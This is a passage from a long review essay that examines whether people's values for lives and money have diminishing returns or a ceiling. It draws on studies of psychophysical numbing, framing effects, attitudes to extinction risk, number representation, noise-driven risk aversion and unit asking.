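People show a similar habit when they set a minimum number of lives to save. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. About two thirds demanded more when the disease was deadlier. Their median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Someone who valued each further life less, but cared only about the number saved, would have named the same minimum for both diseases. Another 28% did so, and their median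 minimum was 100 lives.

Psychophysical numbing could instead mean that each further death adds less to the badness of a disaster. Suppose the badness is the square root of the number of deaths, and that everyone in the two camps would die without help. Saving 4,500 people then reduces the badness by 24 units in the small camp (from 105 to 81), but by only 4.5 in the large one. On this curve, however, each life saved is worth more than the one before. In the small camp, saving the next 4,500 people reduces the badness by another 36 units, and saving the last 2,000 reduces it by 45. Students in the plane study showed a weak form of this pattern. Their average rating was 5.73 when earlier aid had met much of a camp's need and 5.27 when it had met little. Numbing of this kind could therefore at most limit how bad a disaster can be, and it isn't evidence about whether the value of saving lives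 has a ceiling.

People's immediate reactions may even weaken as the numbers grow. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, scanned the brains of 25 people in Britain while they read headlines about anything from one person to tens of thousands in mortal danger. Responses declined as the numbers rose when the danger was in Britain, and were strongest for moderate numbers when it was abroad. The same people gave more of an imaginary government budget to projects that would save more lives, so they evidently didn't think a threat to a thousand Britons was less bad than a threat to one, as their brain responses would imply if those measured utility.

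### Gambles with lives

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Most people chose the certain rescue. Another group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, and that the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Most of this group chose the gamble. *Reference-Point Theory* reports a later version in which the gamble could save 400 people or nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 82% avoided the risk, but when they were described as lives lost, 63% took it.

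If people's choices followed a utility function for lives, choosing the certain rescue would mean that saving 200 people is worth more than a third as much as saving 600. The other group's choice would mean that it is worth less than a third. The outcomes are identical, so no single function fits both choices. A researcher would conclude that each further life counts for less if they used only the first wording, and for more if they used only the second.

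An essay on the website Read the Sequences offers a similar choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. It calls choosing the certain rescue foolish, because the gamble saves 450 people on average and lives do not have diminishing marginal utility. But *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that someone can value every life equally without maximizing the expected number saved, because they may be risk-averse about how many are saved.

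They would have to be very averse to it, though. If their utility for saving n lives is n^b, they prefer the certain 400 only if b is below 0.47, which makes it more curved than a square root. Many people probably choose the certain rescue because it is certain, like the students in Nairobi who were drawn to a sure sum of money.

*Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* describes experiments with fires, air crashes and accidents at sea. People tended to choose the riskier rescue, which in expected utility theory would mean that each further death matters less to them. But their willingness to save one more person did not fall significantly as the number in danger rose. A second set of experiments estimated decision weights separately from the value of lives. Most people gave too little weight to the chance of a bad outcome, which can explain why they took risks. For most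 of them, each further death counted for more than the one before.

This last pattern is a form of catastrophe aversion. Someone who has it would rather accept one certain death than a 1% chance of a hundred deaths, while psychophysical numbing implies the opposite preference. One reason for it, according to Dickert and colleagues, is that each further death does more damage once losses threaten the survival of a whole group. In the emergency experiments, however, people's choices looked reckless because they underweighted the chance that the rescue would fail. An observer who ignored decision weights would have inferred a function that curves in the wrong direction.

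### Gambles with death and life satisfaction

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used gambles to measure how people value better and worse lives. They described five life situations to 300 people in the UK, who typically rated them at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 out of 10 for life satisfaction. Participants then imagined a medical decision in which they could stay at one level for certain or take a gamble that would move them either up or down a level. The level below 2 was death. The risk of moving down started at one in two and fell in steps, to as low as one in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble.

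At every level, the median participant refused a one-in-two risk but accepted a one-in-five risk. Cooper and colleagues put the point of indifference at about 32%, which implies that a step down matters 2.2 times as much as a step up. Acting as policymakers, participants also chose between the same life for everyone and a policy that would benefit most people but harm or kill some, possibly including themselves. They were more cautious in this role. The median participant refused to raise people from 2 to 4 if one in ten would die, but agreed if one in a hundred would.

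The table shows the utilities of someone who gave the median answer every time, with death at 0 and the best life at 1.

| Life satisfaction | Utility in medical decisions | Utility in policy decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.994 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

Both curves flatten sharply. Individuals varied widely, but 79% were averse to risk in their own lives and 87% to unequal policies, excluding gambles that involved death. The true curves may be straighter, because people often give too much weight to small risks. When Cooper and colleagues allowed for this, the curvature shrank but did not disappear.

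The scale stops at 10, so the flattening isn't evidence of a ceiling on how good a life can be. The policy choices concern the share of a population that dies, so they don't show how the value of lives grows with their number. Some participants refused a policy even if it would kill only one person in a million. If these refusals reflect utility, improving 999,999 miserable lives is worth less to these participants than one life, but they may just have thought it wrong to kill anyone for the benefit of others.

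### A choice that nobody seems to have offered

As with money, if the utility of saving lives has a ceiling, then saving some number of lives for certain is better than an even chance of saving any larger number, however large. No experiment seems to have offered people this choice.

A curve that flattens strongly doesn't show that utility has a ceiling. Psychologists often describe numbing with a power function, in which the value of saving n lives is n^b and b is between 0 and 1. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's sense of the size of a war grew as the number of deaths to the power 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. (When people read the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99.) Even if people valued lives this way, their utility would grow without limit, as a square root does.

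The table shows how many lives a gamble must offer to be as good as a certain rescue.

| Value of saving n lives | Even chance, against 100 lives for certain | One-in-a-million chance, against one life for certain |
|---|---|---|
| n | 200 | 1 million |
| √n | 400 | 1 trillion |
| n^0.32 | about 870 | about 6 billion billion |
| n/(100 + n) | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Coin flips are a much better test for a ceiling on utility than tiny probabilities. Someone with the square-root curve, which has no ceiling, would still rather save one person for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people alive. But if someone would rather save 1,000 people for certain than flip a coin to save all of humanity, a power function can explain the choice only if its exponent is below 0.044, which makes the curve almost flat. That choice would be strong evidence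 of a ceiling, or of something very close to one, as long as the person wasn't just drawn to certainty.

Philosophers often discuss less extreme cases. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, one charity saves one person for certain, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people on average, but anyone with an exponent below two thirds would prefer the first. So if most people in a survey chose the first, we would not be much closer to knowing whether their utility is bounded.

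### How much worse is extinction?

Surveys about human extinction do involve billions of lives. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Among people who ranked these from best to worst in that order, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between nobody dying and 80% dying.

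Someone who counted every death equally would give the same answer, because the first step involves four times as many deaths as the second, so this answer doesn't show numbness to large numbers.

The answer changes if future people count too. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives. Extinction would then mean losing over a million times as many lives as a catastrophe that killed 80% of the people alive today. Anyone who valued lives lost by a power function would find the second step, from that catastrophe to extinction, greater than the first unless their exponent was below about 0.05.

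So most respondents were probably not thinking about future lives. When Schubert and colleagues pointed out that survivors could go on to a long future, the share who found the second step greater rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. When they described that future as very long and better than today in every way, the shares rose to 77% and 67%. The rest may have utility that levels off, or they may see no value in bringing happy people into existence. In another of the surveys, people were on average close to neutral about whether an extra happy person makes the world better.

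Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. With eight billion people alive, a 30% risk amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, so these thresholds seem far too high for anyone who counts every life equally.

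However, the thresholds are easy to shift. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. Even a 9.5% risk of extinction means 760 million expected deaths, so by that standard the certain destruction of the city would fall far short of being the top priority. Lowering the threshold had no detectable effect on how people divided resources between preventing extinction and addressing problems such as healthcare and homelessness.

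Coleman and colleagues also gave some people a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Most could apply the method in practice questions, but their median threshold was 20%, compared with 22% for people who had no lesson, and the two groups had the same priorities. People may put healthcare first because they doubt that anyone can do much about extinction, or because they feel they owe more to those who are suffering now. Someone who values eight billion lives eight billion times as much as one could set a high threshold for either reason.

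## Is the compression in how people represent numbers, not in what they value?

People may respond weakly to a large number because each additional bird or dollar matters less to them, or because they fail to grasp how large the number is. In the second case, they could value every bird equally and still pay little more for a larger flock.

Someone who reads a number n forms an internal estimate of it, r(n), which psychologists call a magnitude representation, and then assigns that estimate a value, v(r(n)). An observer sees only v(r(n)). This is logarithmic if r is logarithmic and v is linear, or if r is exact and v is logarithmic, so the observer cannot tell the two cases apart from the person's answers alone.

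In the bird study, 2,000 and 200,000 differ a hundredfold, but their natural logarithms, 7.6 and 12.2, differ by only about 60%. People paid $80 for the smaller number and $88 for the larger. If payments were proportional to the logarithm, the second figure would have been about $128, so logarithmic compression is too weak to explain the payments. The prediction also depends on the unit. If birds are counted in thousands, the logarithms are 0.7 and 5.3, and payments should rise almost eightfold.

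Another problem with this explanation is that people answer in dollars, and they may compress those numbers too. If they perceive both birds and dollars on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold increase in dollars feels as large as a hundredfold increase in birds, so someone who matched the two would pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds. Compression can therefore explain flat payments only if it affects birds more than dollars.

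Researchers can separate how people represent numbers from what they value by studying how people handle numbers when nothing is at stake, or by changing how a number looks while keeping the quantity the same.

### Where people place numbers on a line

*Log or Linear?* (Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, 2008) tested 33 adults and children of the Mundurucu, an indigenous people in the Amazon with few number words and little schooling. Participants saw a line with one dot at its left end and ten dots at its right. They were then given other numbers, as dots, tones or spoken words, and pointed to where each belonged on the line. On average they put 3 or 4 in the middle. The midpoint between 1 and 10 is 5.5 on an evenly spaced scale and about 3.2 on a logarithmic one.

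The same person can use both an even and a compressed number scale. American adults spaced numerals and small sets of dots evenly, but compressed sets of 10 to 100 dots and sequences of tones, which are hard to count. The Mundurucu with the most education spaced Portuguese number words evenly but compressed the number words of their own language.

Western children start out much like the Mundurucu. Kindergarteners may put 10 near the middle of a line from 0 to 100, and over the first years of school they learn to space these numbers evenly. They take longer to learn this for larger numbers. According to *Are Books Like Number Lines?*, second graders are accurate up to 100 but less precise up to 1,000.

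Educated adults have similar trouble with millions and billions. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* describes experiments by David Landy and colleagues in which about half the participants placed such numbers fairly well on a number line. About 35% treated the number words as if they were evenly spaced. They put a million roughly halfway between a thousand and a billion, when it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. To someone who thinks this way, saving a billion lives may seem only twice as good as saving a million, even if they value every life equally. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students' average error was 12 millimetres on a line for millions and 23 millimetres on a line for billions.

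*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) presented the same costs as larger or smaller numbers. About 400 Americans briefly saw the costs of eight government programmes and then ranked the programmes by cost from memory, with a bonus for accuracy. Those who saw national totals ordered an average of 17.9 of the 28 possible pairs correctly, compared with 19.2 for those who saw the cost per person and 14 expected from guessing. Accuracy improved by a similar amount in another experiment that gave costs in an unfamiliar unit, multiples of the cost of the US Capitol's dome. When people chose which of two programmes to fund, they picked the cheaper one 69% of the time if costs were per person and 63% if they were national totals.

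Each programme cost the same in both versions, so people's values cannot explain the difference. But the effects are small and leave most of the flatness in studies like the one on birds unexplained.

Boyce-Jacino and colleagues also suspect that people's mental number scale is more compressed than a logarithm. People rated how well a pandemic relief package would work. Raising the payment from $1,200 to $24,000 per person added about 36 points out of 100 to the rating, while raising the national total from $100 billion to $2 trillion added about 10. Both are twentyfold increases, so they would be equal steps on a logarithmic scale. However, $24,000 would make a large difference to most people's finances, so some of the gap between the ratings may come from how much they value the money.

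### A compressed scale or a blurred one?

The psychologist Jessica Cantlon and colleagues proposed another reading of the Mundurucu results. People may represent numbers on an evenly spaced scale that gets blurrier as the numbers grow, rather than on a logarithmic one. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict that people can distinguish 100 from 200 about as easily as 10 from 20. On a logarithmic scale, 100 and 200 are as far apart as 10 and 20 and equally blurred, while on Cantlon's scale they are ten times as far apart but also ten times as blurred.

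If Cantlon is right, people's sense of a large number is correct on average, and the scale itself does not shrink the value they place on it. The original team's reply, *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"* (Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, 2009), objects that Cantlon's account must then explain why people with an evenly spaced scale would place numbers unevenly. Cantlon's answer is that they go by how similar two numbers seem, not by the distance between them. But some of the same people spaced Portuguese number words evenly, which is hard to explain if they had misunderstood the task.

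Dehaene and colleagues suggest using the shape of people's errors to tell whether they represent numbers on a logarithmic or an evenly spaced scale. Someone who sees 100 dots is as likely to take them for 200 as for 50 if the scale is logarithmic, but as likely to take them for 150 as for 50 if it is evenly spaced. By 2009 the evidence from behaviour and brain recordings favoured the logarithmic scale.

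Placements on a line are weaker evidence than they appear. Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012), in *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, tested 14 unschooled Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea. The adults could count out up to ten pieces of fruit, yet they put every number at one end of the line or the other. Núñez and colleagues point out that 13 of the 35 Mundurucu test runs showed the same pattern. *Money counts* mentions another objection, that people may work out placements by proportional reasoning, without using an inner scale. Results for preschool children are mixed, according to *More linear than log?*.

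Comparisons and estimates are better evidence. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) reviews experiments in which people judged which of two numerals was larger. How quickly they answered depended on the distance between the numbers on a compressed scale, even though they could read both numerals. When people estimate the prices of products, the spread of their answers grows in proportion to the price.

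### How noise can look like risk aversion

Khaw and colleagues used these findings to model someone who wants only to maximize average winnings but behaves as if they disliked risk. The person chooses between a certain sum C and a chance p of a larger sum X.

1. The person registers each sum as its logarithm plus a random error with standard deviation ν.
2. They know roughly what sums to expect. The logarithms of these sums vary around a typical value with standard deviation σ.
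3. An unusually high reading is probably due in part to error, so their best estimate lies between the reading and the typical value. In logarithms, the estimate moves only a fraction β = σ²/(σ² + ν²) as far from the typical value as the reading does.
4. They gamble if p times their estimate of X is greater than their estimate of C.

Because of the random errors, the person doesn't always make the same choice. They choose the gamble half the time when

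X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

Without noise, β is 1 and the person accepts fair odds. Noise lowers β below 1, so the person underestimates the ratio between the two sums and needs better odds. The table shows how large the prize must be for a coin flip to be as attractive as a certain $10.

| Noise (ν) as a share of σ | β | Prize needed on heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | $20.00 |
| one quarter | 0.94 | $20.90 |
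| one half | 0.8 | $23.80 |
| equal | 0.5 | $40.00 |

An economist who ignored the noise would conclude that this person's utility for x dollars is x to the power β. In the last row, that utility would look like a square root, even though the person values every dollar equally.

Khaw and colleagues fitted the model to one participant in Mosteller and Nogee's early experiment with Harvard students and National Guardsmen. The participant could pay five cents for an even chance of a prize. When the prize was 10.7 cents, slightly more than the 10 cents that would make the bet fair, the participant accepted about half the time.

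The model avoids the problem Rabin found with small bets, because noise makes people proportionally as cautious about cents as about dollars. Khaw and colleagues tested this prediction with 20 students at Columbia University. Each student made several hundred choices between a sure amount, ranging from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of up to four times that amount. How often they gambled depended almost entirely on the ratio of the two sums. The model also fitted their choices better than standard models that combine a curved utility function with random error.

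Compression in how people represent numbers can also explain why they seek risk when they face losses. If they underestimate how much larger the uncertain loss is than the certain one, the gamble looks better than it should. This could also explain why choices reversed in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem when the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost.

Khaw and colleagues do not think people make every decision this way. Nobody chooses $20 over $22 because the numbers feel similar, and people can calculate expected values with effort. The model also assumes small stakes, so it leaves open whether marginal utility falls over large sums. It predicts that people's caution, relative to the stakes, stays the same as prizes grow, which is hard to reconcile with Holt and Laury's finding that people became more cautious as real prizes grew.

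### Do people with a blurrier sense of number take fewer risks?

If noise causes risk aversion, people who represent numbers less precisely should be more risk-averse. Khaw and colleagues found that the students who chose less consistently were also more risk-averse, and a replication found the same.

This correlation alone proves little, because ordinary preferences can also link randomness and caution. Sung and Wincelberg discuss a 2018 result that, in a common type of noisy-choice model, a more risk-averse person can be more likely than a less risk-averse one to choose the riskier option. A more curved utility function can shrink the difference in utility between two options, so random error decides more of the choices. The correlation might therefore arise because curved utility makes people inconsistent, not because noise makes them cautious.

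A better test measures people's number sense separately from their choices about money. *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations* (2023) did this with a task in which people only judged quantities while a scanner recorded their brain activity. People who represented quantities more noisily, both in their judgements and in their parietal cortex (a region towards the back of the brain that responds to quantity), were more risk-averse when choosing about money.

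In *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) scanned 30 people twice while they chose between a sure 5 to 28 Swiss francs and a 55% chance of a larger sum. Participants saw the two sums one after the other as clouds of coins, so they had to remember the first. The researchers expected memory to add noise and pull the first sum towards the average, which would make small sums seem larger and large sums smaller.

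The choices fit this prediction. When the risky prize came first, people treated a sure 5 francs as about equal to a 55% chance of 8.60, which pays slightly less than 5 on average. They treated a sure 28 francs as about equal to a 55% chance of 75, although a prize of 51 would have been enough to match 28 on average. The slight taste for risk at low stakes could be chance, but whether the risky prize came first or second clearly affected choices at every stake size. A similar experiment with 58 people and ordinary numerals found the same pattern.

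De Hollander and colleagues also used the scans to estimate how precisely a person's parietal cortex represented the first sum on each trial. When the representation was noisier, people chose less consistently and departed further from risk neutrality, by 18.5 percentage points compared with 16.7 on less noisy trials. The difference is small, partly because the scans are a crude measure. The sums decoded from them had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the sums on the screen.

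These studies show only correlations between brain activity and choices, but *Risk preferences causally rely on parietal magnitude representations* describes an experiment that disrupted the parietal cortex with magnetic pulses. Participants' perception of small sums became noisier, they overestimated those sums, and they took more risks. This supports the idea that number perception affects choices, but it contradicts the simple rule that noise makes people cautious. How noise changes risk-taking depends on which sums it affects and what the person expects.

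These experiments make it likely that an imprecise sense of number contributes to people's caution when tens of dollars or francs are at stake, but they don't show how much it contributes when someone has weeks to think about a fortune.

### Judging a death toll by its rank

People might also have no lasting scale for numbers. According to a theory called decision by sampling, they judge a quantity by comparing it with others they remember, and its subjective size is its rank among them. Christopher Olivola explains in the British Academy Review (2010) how he and Namika Sagara applied the theory to numbers of deaths.

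The number of deaths in disasters roughly follows a power law, so small disasters are common and very large ones are rare. Suppose a tenth of the disasters someone remembers killed at least 10 people, a hundredth killed at least 100, and so on. A disaster that kills 10 people then ranks above 90% of those remembered, and one that kills 20 ranks above 95%. Ten more deaths raise a toll of 1,000 only from the 99.9th percentile to the 99.901st. Counting how many remembered disasters were smaller is therefore enough to make each further death seem to matter less.

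If this is right, people who hear about different disasters should judge deaths differently. When Olivola and Sagara changed the death tolls that participants saw, the participants' choices between risky and certain losses of life also changed. In their survey of people in four countries, sensitivity to further deaths fell more steeply in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common. The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey because the countries differ in many other ways.

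The results show that the examples people have seen influence how shocking a death toll seems and how they gamble over it. This doesn't establish Olivola's conclusion that people have no stable value for lives underneath these judgements, because someone can find two disasters equally shocking and still think it far more important to prevent the larger one.

### A limit in the signal

These theories differ on whether choices should look bounded. A logarithm has no upper limit, and neither does the power function in Khaw and colleagues' model. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, a later experiment by Khaw, Li and Woodford, found a log-linear relationship between a lottery's prize and what people would pay for it, which also implies no upper limit.

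A rank does have a ceiling, because nothing can rank above 100%. In the example above, a toll of n deaths has a rank of 1 − 1/n, which is bounded even if the person values every life equally. Neurons also have a maximum firing rate, so if a neuron fires faster for more valuable prizes, its rate must stop rising above some prize value.

But that prize can change. In 2009 the neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported that neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in valuing rewards, adjust to the range of values on offer. When the range is wider, their firing rises less with each unit of value. For example, a neuron that fires at most 100 times a second can add ten spikes a second for each euro if the best prize is €10, but only a tenth of a spike a second if it is €1,000. Human behaviour is consistent with a similar adjustment. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment in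 which people compared numbers more accurately, and chose between lotteries more consistently, when the numbers covered a narrower range.

Choices that rely on such signals could fit a bounded utility function in any one setting, so decision utility in that setting would have a ceiling. But the ceiling would move when the range changed, as it did for the students in Rotterdam who played *Deal or No Deal* for larger prizes. It would limit how the person registers a prize, not how much they value it. People can also get past the ceiling by calculating. An official who feels no difference between a million deaths and a billion can still divide one number by the other and act on the answer.

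Compression in how people represent numbers does not show that their values are linear, because both can be curved. Suppose someone's choices fit a power function with an exponent of 0.4, and a separate test shows that they represent numbers with an exponent of 0.8. The exponent for value is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so even if they grasped the numbers perfectly, they would value an amount 100 times as large only 10 times as much.

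## Do people stand by their insensitivity to numbers when they compare and reflect?

Each person in the bird study considered only one number, which psychologists call single evaluation. In joint evaluation, people judge two or more quantities side by side. Most people would want to see the alternatives before making an important decision, so joint evaluation is a natural test of whether they stand by the insensitivity to numbers found in single evaluation.

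Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, recounts an experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee with two dictionaries. One had 5,000 entries and was in mint condition, and the other had 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only the smaller dictionary offered more than people who saw only the larger one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Without a comparison, people can still tell that a torn cover is bad, but few know how many entries a dictionary should have.

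In a similar experiment with dishes, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so its owner could throw out the broken ones and still have seven more intact pieces. The preference reversed when people saw both sets side by side. A replication with 403 people, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), confirmed that people often place a higher value on the option that offers less when they see only one option, but found weaker support for the reversal.

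Comparison also affects how people respond to numbers of animals and people. In another experiment that Erlandsson cites, people who considered only one number would give no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100, but those who considered both would give almost twice as much for 200. In *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021) showed 1,348 people several appeals for groups of between one and twelve people in need. Participants gave more to larger groups even when the appeals came in random order, so they weren't simply raising each donation a little above the last.

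### Saving more people or a larger share

Erlandsson also tested whether comparison weakens people's preference for saving a large share of those in danger. One medical project would treat four of four patients (four of five in a second study), and the other would treat six of 100. Some participants rated one project from 0 to 100. Others saw both projects. Some of them rated both and divided money between them, and the rest had to choose one.

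| | 4 of 4 patients | 6 of 100 patients | 4 of 5 patients | 6 of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating when seen alone | 73 | 44 | 74 | 50 |
| Rating when seen together | 80 | 63 | 70 | 58 |
| Share of the money | 54% | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| Share of people choosing it | 46% | 54% | 38% | 62% |

Comparing the projects moved people towards the one that would treat six, but only small majorities chose it. With only about 60 or 70 people making each choice, opinion may really have been evenly divided. People still cared about proportions when the numbers were equal. When they had to choose between treating six of six patients and six of 100, 84% in one study and 77% in the other chose six of six, although Erlandsson had suggested that anyone who found the projects equally good could let a random number decide.

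People abandoned some other reasons for helping fewer patients, but not all of them. They preferred saving three unidentified patients to one identified patient, but 70% chose to treat one relative over three strangers, and few of them would call that choice a mistake.

### Asking about one person first

In unit asking, people say what they would give to help one person before they say what they would give to help a whole group. *Unit Asking* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method as a way to raise more money for charity. In one study, people imagined donating towards Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Those who were asked about only one child offered about $15, and those who were asked about only the whole group offered about $18. Those who were asked about one child and then all 20 offered much more for the group.

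Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, repeated this study twice and found the same effect, but only about a quarter to a half as large. Even without prompting, his participants offered more for 20 children than for one, so they had less insensitivity to overcome. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), in *Unit Asking*, found that the method also raised donations for animals and the environment.

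Unit asking doesn't always work. *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies of the method with 3,442 Americans. Participants imagined working for an aid organization that could send medicine to remote villages in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They rated from 0 to 100 how important each project was, how high a priority it was and how much it deserved funding.

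In the first study, some participants rated a project for one or three people in one village before they rated a project for four people in another. They gave the second project an average of 67, compared with 72 from everyone else. In the second study, the larger project helped 20 people. Rating a project for one person first again lowered the larger project's ratings, from 82 to 76 for 20 children and from 78 to 71 for 20 adults, but it made no difference for a mixed group. Moche and colleagues suggest that people who had just approved one project felt they had used up part of the budget or done their share.

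In the third study, some participants learned about all 20 children in a village and rated the importance of helping one of them before they rated the whole project. This time, rating one child first raised the rating of the whole project to 87, compared with 82 among people who rated only the whole project and 80 among people who first rated a project for a child in another village. Moche and colleagues conclude that both questions should be about the same project. However, Johnson and Finkel got higher answers for 100 American lives from people who had first valued one life on its own.

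But higher ratings for the group don't necessarily mean that people are more sensitive to numbers. Participants who first considered one of the 20 children rated helping that child at 80, 7 points below the whole project. Those who first considered a child in another village rated helping that child at 64, 16 points below the project for 20. Asking about one of the 20 therefore raised both ratings but narrowed the gap between them. The top of the scale may have limited the gap, but the ratings give little reason to think that these participants cared more about the number of children. Moche and colleagues also asked for the maximum acceptable cost of each project, but the answers were erratic, and unit asking did not significantly raise them in any of the studies.

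A better test is to vary the size of the group. In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023), Maier, Caviola and colleagues did this in four donation studies with 2,045 people. They also tested a sequential version, which asked about more and more people until it reached the whole group. Both versions raised donations, but people offered no more for larger groups than for smaller ones. Maier and colleagues concluded that unit asking gives donations a single boost, regardless of group size.

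### Diminishing returns to utility itself

In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, Greene and Baron (2001) asked participants to judge how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were. Participants gave less weight to differences at the high end. They also rated the utility of each outcome for the person who would get it, then judged distributions described by these ratings instead of by dollars or years. They again gave less weight to differences at the high end, and to the same degree. By the terms of the task, this was a mistake, because the utility ratings already accounted for any decline in the value of extra money or years.

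This is a mistake because the utility ratings already reflect diminishing returns. Suppose a participant's ratings are the square roots of incomes, so that $10,000 has a utility of 100, $40,000 has 200 and $90,000 has 300. If she also judges distributions of income by adding up the square roots, she finds two people with $40,000 each as good as one with $10,000 and one with $90,000, because both pairs add up to 400. In terms of utility, the first pair has 200 and 200, and the second has 100 and 300. If she takes square roots again, the first pair scores 28.3 and the second 27.3, so she now prefers the first pair, although everyone is as well off as before.

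She could defend her preference by saying that helping the badly off matters more, even when the gain in utility is the same. But then she should dislike inequality of income more than inequality of utility, because a richer person gains less utility from a dollar and each unit of that utility also counts for less. In the example, she would have to judge incomes by their fourth root. Greene and Baron's participants disliked both kinds of inequality equally, so this defence can't make their answers consistent.

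In one experiment, people were also averse to risk when a gamble's prizes were amounts of utility. A person can dislike risk in how good their life is without being inconsistent, but they should then be even more cautious about money than about utility.

Greene and Baron think people apply a sensible rule of thumb to a scale that already accounts for it. The rule is that more of a good thing helps less when someone already has plenty. A general tendency to compress numbers, which *Assessing “Economic Value”* links to how people value sums of money, could have a similar effect. In either case, people's judgements about numbers of lives could show diminishing returns even if they would say, on reflection, that every life counts equally.

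### Is insensitivity to numbers a mistake?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the psychologist Paul Slovic treat insensitivity to numbers as a failure. They argue that people picture one oil-soaked bird or one hungry child, and that the feeling this produces hardly changes with the number in danger. If they are right, people should want to correct their answers once they notice this. Others reply that no answer to a single question is wrong, because there is no correct price for saving 2,000 birds, and a donor may care more about helping, fairness or her own projects than about the total number saved.

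The polar bear experiment supports Yudkowsky and Slovic, because people who saw both numbers offered much more for the larger one. Comparison itself affects answers, since it draws attention to whatever differs between the options, and people may guess that the researcher expects a higher answer for a higher number. But it also gives people information they need, because someone who doesn't know whether 100 polar bears is a lot can hardly have a firm view that 200 are worth no more.

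The evidence that feelings cause this insensitivity is weaker. In seven studies of how people value products, Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020, *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive*) found that quick, effortless judgement can make each further unit count for more as well as for less. Baron and Greene (1996, *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*) favour the explanation that people concentrate on the most prominent feature of a choice and neglect the quantity. Baron (1997, *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*) similarly argues that people often judge how important a good is, regardless of how much of it is on offer. For example, someone asked what they would pay to save 2,000 birds may answer according to how much they care about birds.

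Any price for either set of dishes is reasonable by itself, but the two prices can conflict. Someone who would pay more for the 24 pieces than for the larger set, which includes them, has made a mistake unless the broken dishes are a nuisance. Paying the same amount for different numbers of birds doesn't involve such a contradiction. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) conclude that a survey isn't invalid just because it finds no statistically detectable sensitivity to quantity.

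Other motives could explain flat answers, but the evidence for them is mixed. Baron and Greene's 11 experiments were generally inconsistent with the ideas that people think of their answer as a contribution, pay for the warm feeling of taking part, or have a fixed budget for each kind of good. A concern for fairness may even make people more sensitive to numbers. In an experiment described in Behavioral Scientist's *Spreading the Wealth*, donors who saw animals separately gave an average of 42 cents when there were more animals and 33 cents when there were fewer. Donors who saw the animals as a single unit gave 35 cents either way. People who want each animal to get something have a reason to give more when there are more animals, even if they never think about the total.

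The donation studies by Maier and colleagues fit the view that donations measure something other than how much people value the result. In a fifth study, with 537 people, they used contingent valuation instead of asking for donations, and answers rose with the quantity however they asked the question. So the same people might give a fixed amount to charity and still think a larger rescue is worth more.

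Whether a donor is making a mistake also depends on what she is trying to do. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) report that many donors see giving as a matter of personal preference, while many others want to do as much good as possible but have misconceptions about how to do it. A donor who gives $25 to whatever cause moves her isn't making a mistake, but one who wants to save as many birds as she can is making one if she gives the same amount whether it saves 2,000 or 200,000, because she has neglected something that matters to her.

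### More sensitive or fully proportional?

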